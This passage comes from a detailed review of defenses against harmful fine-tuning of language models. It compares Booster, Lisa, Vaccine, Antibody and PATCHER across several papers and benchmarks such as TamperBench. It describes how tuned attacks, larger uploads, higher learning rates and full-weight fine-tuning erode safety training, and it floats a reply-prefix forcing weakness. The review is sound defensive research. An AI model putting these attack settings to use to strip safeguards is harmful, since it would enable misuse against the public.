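Combining these runs with those in the main table separates the effect of more training steps from that of more harmful data, because some pairs have the same number of harmful examples:

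| Harmful examples | Total examples | Steps | SFT | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |

The longer run in every pair did more damage, even though the added examples were all harmless and the model saw each harmful example 20 times in both runs. This supports the group's earlier suspicion that the number of steps itself matters. A defense that prepares the model for one short step would likely weaken as training continues.

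The number of steps may also explain Booster's worst result among the four customer tasks, which was on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The group trained on 700 examples for 100 passes, or 7,000 steps. Booster scored 36.7, barely better than SFT's 40.7, while Lisa scored 14.3. Booster did much better than Lisa on AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic, scoring 7.1 against Lisa's 16.8. Averaged over all four tasks, their scores are nearly the same, at 14.6 for Booster and 15.0 for Lisa, but Booster's accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

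### Sensitivity to the settings

The first table varies λ with α at 0.1, and the second varies α with λ at 5.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 27.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 77.2 |

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 31.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 78.0 | 75.3 |

Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 made the model more than twice as harmful as one with no defense, though accuracy was still 92.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long step makes training unstable and no longer resembles a real harmful perturbation. They think too large a λ prevents the model from learning the alignment data properly.

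The one-weight example also suggests that too strong a penalty may teach the model the harmful data. With λ = 5 and α = 0.5, the combined minimum moves from 0.5 to 2.5, close to the harmful optimum at 3. But the example does not explain all the results. If the penalty were simply λα‖∇h‖, only the product of λ and α would matter. Yet λ = 5 with α = 0.01 gave a score of 4.7, while λ = 1 with α = 0.1, which has twice the product, gave 26.0. Either the approximation misses something important about real training or the results vary widely from run to run.

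Booster also needs enough harmful data. It scored 5.1 with 50 harmful examples in the alignment stage, about as well as with 5,000. It scored 54.0 with 20 examples and 65.9 with 5, both much worse than SFT. The authors explain that so few examples cannot represent the attack. The model may also have memorised them, which would flatten the loss only on those examples. Fifty examples are easy to collect, so a careful provider can avoid this problem.

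The authors acknowledge that the best values for Booster's settings, λ and α, differ between tasks and that the provider must choose them before it knows what customers will upload. They used one pair of values for all four tasks, which is the fair way to test Booster. Their attacks also used fixed training settings, whereas *TamperBench* (2026) searches for the most harmful ones.

### The low starting harmful loss

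Huang's presentation slides show an ideal curve for Booster, in which the harmful loss starts high and stays high however long the attacker trains. In the experiments, the loss started much lower than under SFT, which Huang and colleagues call a "strange phenomenon". It then fell more slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was higher than under SFT.

Before safety training, the loss on harmful data was 1.582. Ordinary SFT raised it to 3.920, and Booster raised it only to 1.736. If the loss is the usual average per token (a word or part of a word), the SFT model gives each token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 2%, and the Booster model gives it about 18%, close to the 21% before safety training. Both models learned the safe answers, with alignment losses below 0.02.

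The authors conjecture that smoothing the harmful loss changes how safety training carries over to harmful answers. The side effect in the one-weight example fits this conjecture, because the penalty works against any push towards regions where the harmful loss is higher and steeper.

A model with a low harmful loss can still be safe in normal use. On Gemma2-9B, the Booster model's harmful score before fine-tuning was 0.7, compared with 1.5 for SFT. But the low loss suggests that the model refuses because it is very likely to begin with a safe answer, and that harmful text remains nearly as probable as before once an answer has begun harmfully. An attacker who could force the first words of a reply might therefore obtain harmful answers more easily from a Booster model than from an ordinary one. The Booster experiments do not test this.

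### Cost, and combinations with Lisa and Vaccine

Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster, 1.06 with Vaccine and 0.54 with SFT. Booster also needed 57.9 GB of memory, compared with 49.3 GB for SFT. The provider runs safety training only once, and fine-tuning a customer's model then takes six minutes, the same as without a defense. If Lisa adds 8.3% to those six minutes, as the Lisa paper's timings suggest, it adds about 30 seconds per customer. At that rate, Lisa's added time would exceed the extra 1.3 hours that Booster takes over SFT after roughly 160 customers.

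A provider can also use both methods. Huang and colleagues tested the combination on Llama2-7B with GSM8K, the mathematics task. The table's averages cover harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.2, and its last two columns give results for a larger upload with p = 0.1.

| Method | Average harmful score | Average accuracy | Harmful score, n = 2,000 | Accuracy, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.60 | 15.55% | 58.6 | 19.3% |
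| Vaccine | 14.50 | 13.43% | 36.9 | 19.1% |
| Lisa | 10.38 | 12.00% | 9.8 | 16.1% |
| Booster | 11.48 | 18.05% | 38.5 | 21.3% |
| Booster + Lisa | 1.88 | 13.83% | 2.0 | 16.1% |

On this task, Booster alone is no better than Vaccine at 2,000 examples, and Lisa is much safer than either. Adding Lisa to Booster nearly eliminates the harmful answers at both sizes, but on average the model solves about a quarter fewer problems than with Booster alone. On the newer models, the loss of accuracy is much smaller or absent. Compared with Booster alone, the combination lowers the harmful score on Gemma2-9B from 2.3 to 1.1 and raises accuracy from 58.4% to 61.1%. On Qwen2-7B, it lowers the harmful score from 4.9 to 1.7 and accuracy from 70.0% to 69.1%.

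Combining Booster with Vaccine helps less. The provider computes Vaccine's embedding shift on the alignment data and adds Booster's penalty as before, which takes four passes per step. Averaged over uploads of 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score was 41.2, against 45.1 for Booster alone and 62.1 for Vaccine alone. At 2,500 examples, the combination still scored 68.7. These runs used 500 alignment examples instead of 5,000, which raised Booster's score at the default attack from 8.3 to 26.6, so Booster may need far more alignment data than harmful data. In September 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) returned to the idea of combining the two defenses.

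### Why the two papers' scores differ

Lisa averages 39.58 in its own paper and 21.88 in the Booster paper because the experiments differed, not because Lisa improved. The main difference is that the Booster experiments started from a safer model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the undefended model scored 1.3 in the Booster paper and 34.6 in the Lisa paper. The Booster experiments also used a larger LoRA adapter (rank 32 instead of 8) and uploads of 1,000 examples instead of 5,000.

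Lisa did worse relative to SFT in the Booster paper than in the Lisa paper. Both papers tested it on 1,000 SST-2 examples with p = 0.1 and found a harmful score about 10 points below SFT's. That reduction was about nine tenths of SFT's rise above the model's starting score in the Lisa paper, but less than a third of SFT's rise above the clean-data score in the Booster paper.

Booster's lead over Lisa could partly reflect a weak proximal term in the version of Lisa used for comparison. Huang and colleagues set the term's strength, ρ, to 0.01 after a search that included the original default of 1. In the Lisa paper, ρ = 0.01 gave a harmful score of 50.0, no better than the 49.0 without the term. However, the Booster comparison used a different setup, which may have called for a smaller ρ.

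## Do Lisa and Booster hold up in other researchers' tests?

The Booster experiments used attacks with fixed settings. *TamperBench*, which researchers at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions presented at the KDD conference in 2026, let the attacker search for better settings. The researchers wrote their own version of Booster from the algorithm in its paper and applied it to three newer models: Llama-3-8B, its safety-trained version Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B. They did the same with six other alignment-stage defenses. They did not test Lisa or other fine-tuning-stage defenses, which cannot protect published weights.

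### Booster against a tuned attack

The benchmark has nine attacks, seven of them malicious. Six of the malicious attacks fine-tune the model only on harmful examples, and the seventh shifts the model's internal representations while it runs. The other two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text. For each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials, using an automatic search that chose the learning rate, number of steps and other settings based on earlier trials. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

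That limit excludes attacks that severely damage the model's general abilities. Without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 for whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. These scores are not comparable with the harmful score in the Georgia Tech papers. With the settings from its original paper, Booster made almost no difference under the malicious attacks. Its average score was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85.

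The other defenses did little better. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two of the researchers had helped develop CRL, another of the seven defenses, and it failed in the same way as Booster, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

The reimplementation of Booster is also unlikely to be faulty. When the researchers ran a LoRA attack on Llama2-7B, the model for which Huang and colleagues developed Booster, the undefended model scored 0.18 and the Booster model 0.03, so the code works under conditions close to the original ones. But the attack was mild, since it got the undefended model only to 0.18, and the test doesn't show that Booster ever withstood a strong attack.

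Booster also made the model less capable before anyone attacked it. At its default settings, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 from about 0.45, a loss of nearly a third. The Georgia Tech experiments could not have detected this because they measured accuracy only on the customer's task after fine-tuning, and a model can label the sentiment of film reviews correctly even after losing much of its general knowledge.

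### A weaker attack and a retuned Booster

Booster is sensitive to its settings, λ and α, and the default values come from experiments on older models, so the researchers retuned it. They weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data and searched for the version that did the most damage to the undefended model. They then ran 30 trials to find the Booster settings that best resisted that version. Finally, they searched for new attacks on the retuned model, to also test Booster against attacks it had not been tuned to resist.

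Under the weakened attack, retuned Booster scored 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. *TamperBench* reports both as reductions from 0.56, but does not make clear whether 0.56 is the score of the undefended model or of Booster at its default settings. If it is the score of default Booster, the reductions measure how much retuning helped, not how much Booster itself did.

Either way, the protection on Qwen3-8B is substantial, and the result on Llama-3-8B is poor for such a small attack. The attack's 64 steps, at 16 examples each, cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. In the Booster paper's default experiment, the model is trained on 100 harmful examples 20 times each.

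Retuning also reduced the loss on MMLU-Pro for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.14 to 0.08. It did not help against the full-strength LoRA attack, where every version of Booster, default or retuned, scored at least 0.82.

### Which attacker is a fair test?

The main benchmark arguably tests Booster against the wrong kind of attacker. Huang and colleagues built Booster for a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself and receives uploads in which a minority of the examples are harmful. The benchmark's attacker holds the weights, trains on harmful data alone and can try dozens of settings. *TamperBench* acknowledges that several of the defenses, including Booster, were meant for weaker attacks. The Georgia Tech survey also doubted that anyone could defend published weights, so Booster's failure on the benchmark should not have surprised Huang and colleagues.

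The objection is partly fair, but acting on it would mean giving up one of the main advantages of alignment-stage defenses, that they stay in the weights when a company publishes them. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also calls such defenses fragile and proposes repairing the model after fine-tuning instead. It isn't independent evidence, since Huang also co-wrote *Booster*, and criticizing earlier defenses helps make the case for its new method.

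The weakened attack partly addresses the objection. A harmful ratio of 2% is realistic for a careless customer whose upload has been filtered. But the attacker still chooses the learning rate, anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, whereas in the Georgia Tech threat model the customer controls only the data. A fairer test of Booster would let the provider control training, as Booster's competitors have done in their tests.

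### Lisa and Booster when the provider runs the training

*Antibody*, which researchers at Monash University released in March 2026, presents a new defense and compares it with Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. In its default test setup, the customer uploads 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and the provider fine-tunes with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Most results are averages over three runs.

The Monash group also rebuilt the data, using three separate harmful datasets for the alignment stage, the attack and the final test. They had found, as another group had earlier, that these datasets overlapped in previous work, including the Booster paper. The overlap could make Booster look more effective than it is, because the attack might contain examples the model had already trained against.

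The table gives harmful scores averaged over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Vaccine | 35.8 | 25.5 | 47.2 |
| Lisa | 16.6 | 12.5 | 27.0 |
| Booster | 13.1 | 3.2 | 23.3 |
| Booster + Lisa | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Antibody | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

Lisa and Booster both work on this data, which their authors did not prepare. Booster removes about 40% to 90% of the harm, depending on the model, and Lisa removes about 30% to 50%. Vaccine doesn't work, and on two of the three models it is worse than no defense. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task, Booster's accuracy is 1.4 points higher than SFT's, and Lisa's is 0.8 points lower.

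The combination of Booster and Lisa gives the most encouraging result. Its harmful score averages 2.1 across the three models, compared with 31.9 for SFT and 2.2 for Antibody, and its accuracy is half a point higher than SFT's. In the Booster paper, Llama2-7B solved fewer mathematics problems with the combination than with undefended SFT. In this test, it solves slightly more (12.2% against 10.9%), but fewer than with Booster alone (16.3%).

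Researchers who propose a new defense benefit if older ones look weak, and the Monash group doesn't describe tuning Lisa or Booster. In one of the group's own experiments, recalculating λ at every step instead of holding it fixed lowered Booster's harmful score on AG News from 15.9 to 9.0, which suggests that Booster had room to improve. Yet a pair of untuned older methods still matched the new defense, so weak baselines can't explain much of what the table shows about Lisa and Booster. If anything, the table may understate how well they work.

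Antibody's design suggests why combining the two stages helps so much. In the alignment stage, it flattens the harmful loss much as Booster does. In the fine-tuning stage, it gives each of the customer's examples a score:

r = log(probability of the customer's answer / probability of a refusal)

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. The provider weights each example in a batch in proportion to eʳ, where r is its score. In a batch of two, examples with scores of 2 and −2 get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the model learns almost entirely from the first example. On GSM8K, the flattening alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0, and adding the weights lowered it to 4.4. Adding an alignment-stage term that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step lowered it to 1.2.

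*Antibody* also confirms several weaknesses that the original papers had found:

- **Larger uploads.** With p = 0.2 on GSM8K, Booster's harmful score rose from 1.6 at 500 examples to 9.1 at 1,000, 31.8 at 1,500 and 44.5 at 2,500.
- **General instructions.** On AlpacaEval, with 100 passes over the data, Booster scored 36.9 and SFT 39.5. Lisa scored 11.4, which was also better than Antibody's 24.2. The researchers ran this test only once.
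- **Mathematics.** Over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.25, Lisa's average accuracy on GSM8K was 9.4%, compared with 11.3% for SFT and 16.2% for Booster.
- **Small alignment sets.** When the researchers cut Booster's alignment and harmful data from about 5,000 examples each to 1,000, its average harmful score on Llama2-7B tripled, from 13.1 to 39.3.

Relative to SFT, Booster took more time and Lisa used more memory than Huang and colleagues had measured. Booster's safety training took 5.1 hours, compared with one hour for SFT. The Booster paper had found a little more than a threefold increase. Lisa added no measurable time to fine-tuning, but it used 53.9 GB of memory, compared with 40.1 GB for SFT. The Lisa paper had found an increase of only about 3 GB.

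### Refusing less but answering more safely

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals*, a paper from the University of Louisville for a November 2026 workshop, tests a hybrid called VaccineBooster, which closely resembles the combination of Vaccine and Booster that Huang and colleagues had already tried. The researchers trained every variant for the same number of passes and fine-tuned Llama2-7B on partly harmful data. They separately measured how often the model refused and how harmful its answers were, as rated by OpenAI's moderation model.

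With Booster alone, the model refused 50% of the harmful prompts, more than with any other method, while the hybrid had the lowest moderation score, at 0.315. The two results are compatible because a model can answer a harmful prompt too vaguely or cautiously for the answer to count as harmful. The researchers suggest that the Vaccine part of the hybrid mainly affects what the model writes and the Booster part mainly affects whether it refuses. Their evidence for Booster's effect on refusals is weak, because the refusal rate did not change consistently when they varied the strength of Booster's term.

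The evaluation used ten prompts and one run per configuration, so a refusal rate of 50% means five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The researchers call the trade-off an observed pattern, not a statistically established effect. The experiment is too small to change the assessment of Booster.

### Changing all the weights

The provider in the Monash experiments trains only small LoRA adapters. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies fine-tuning that changes every weight. Most of its authors are at Tsinghua University, and one has a Georgia Tech address. They propose a defense called PATCHER, which extends the simulated attack from one step to hundreds. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original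 model for 1,000 steps to keep both f(w) and f(w + δ) low, so that the model gives safe answers with and without that change, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Reusing δ avoids having to simulate a new attack at every step.

The main test uses 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems, so the harmful data is a minority, as in the Georgia Tech threat model. The tested model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is much smaller than those in the Booster paper. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. This rate is the percentage of answers that a judge model gives its highest harmfulness rating.

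| Fine-tuning method | Learning rate | SFT | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.5 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 | 51.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.9 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 63.3 |
| All weights | 10⁻⁵ | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |

When fine-tuning changes all the weights, Booster is no better than SFT and Vaccine is worse. The results were similar on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. These results count against the reply that Booster fails only when the attacker's data is entirely harmful. Huang and colleagues can hardly call full fine-tuning unrealistic, since their own survey ranks it as more realistic than LoRA.

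The Tsinghua group reported more about how it tuned its baselines than the Monash group did. It tried 16 combinations of settings for Booster and eight strengths for Vaccine, and reported which it chose. But the resulting Booster model performed poorly. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it scored 14.6% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, while the SFT model scored 35.7%. In the first LoRA setting of the table, it solved 8.0% of the mathematics problems and SFT solved 16.0%, the reverse of what both Huang and colleagues and the Monash group had found. Booster may work badly on such a small model, or the search may have chosen settings that made the model safe but damaged its abilities. The paper calls the chosen settings the best-performing but doesn't say by what measure.

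The results also depend on the judge. When the researchers had four other models grade the all-weights experiment, Booster scored 11 to 17 points worse than SFT instead of about level with it, and PATCHER's lead over SFT shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6. No judge rated Booster safer than SFT, but the size of PATCHER's advantage is much less certain than the table suggests.

One result mildly favours Booster. Against three kinds of prompt-based attack, which don't change the model's weights, the average success rate was 46% for Booster, 54% for SFT and 79% for Vaccine. Booster's low harmful loss was a reason to suspect that a Booster model might be easier to trick than an ordinary one. These results don't support that suspicion, but none of the attacks forces the first words of the model's reply, where the weakness would most likely appear.

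The learning rate also had a large effect in the LoRA rows. Under plain SFT at rank 32, raising it fivefold increased the attack success rate from 1.3% to 67.5% and lowered accuracy on the mathematics task from 16.0% to 9.0%. Keeping the lower rate protected the model far better than any of the defenses did at the higher rate, without reducing accuracy. Kwak and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning on harmless data, and the Monash group also found that Booster's harmful score climbs quickly as the learning rate rises. A provider that lets customers set their own learning rate gives up much of this protection, which puts it closer to the situation in *TamperBench*.
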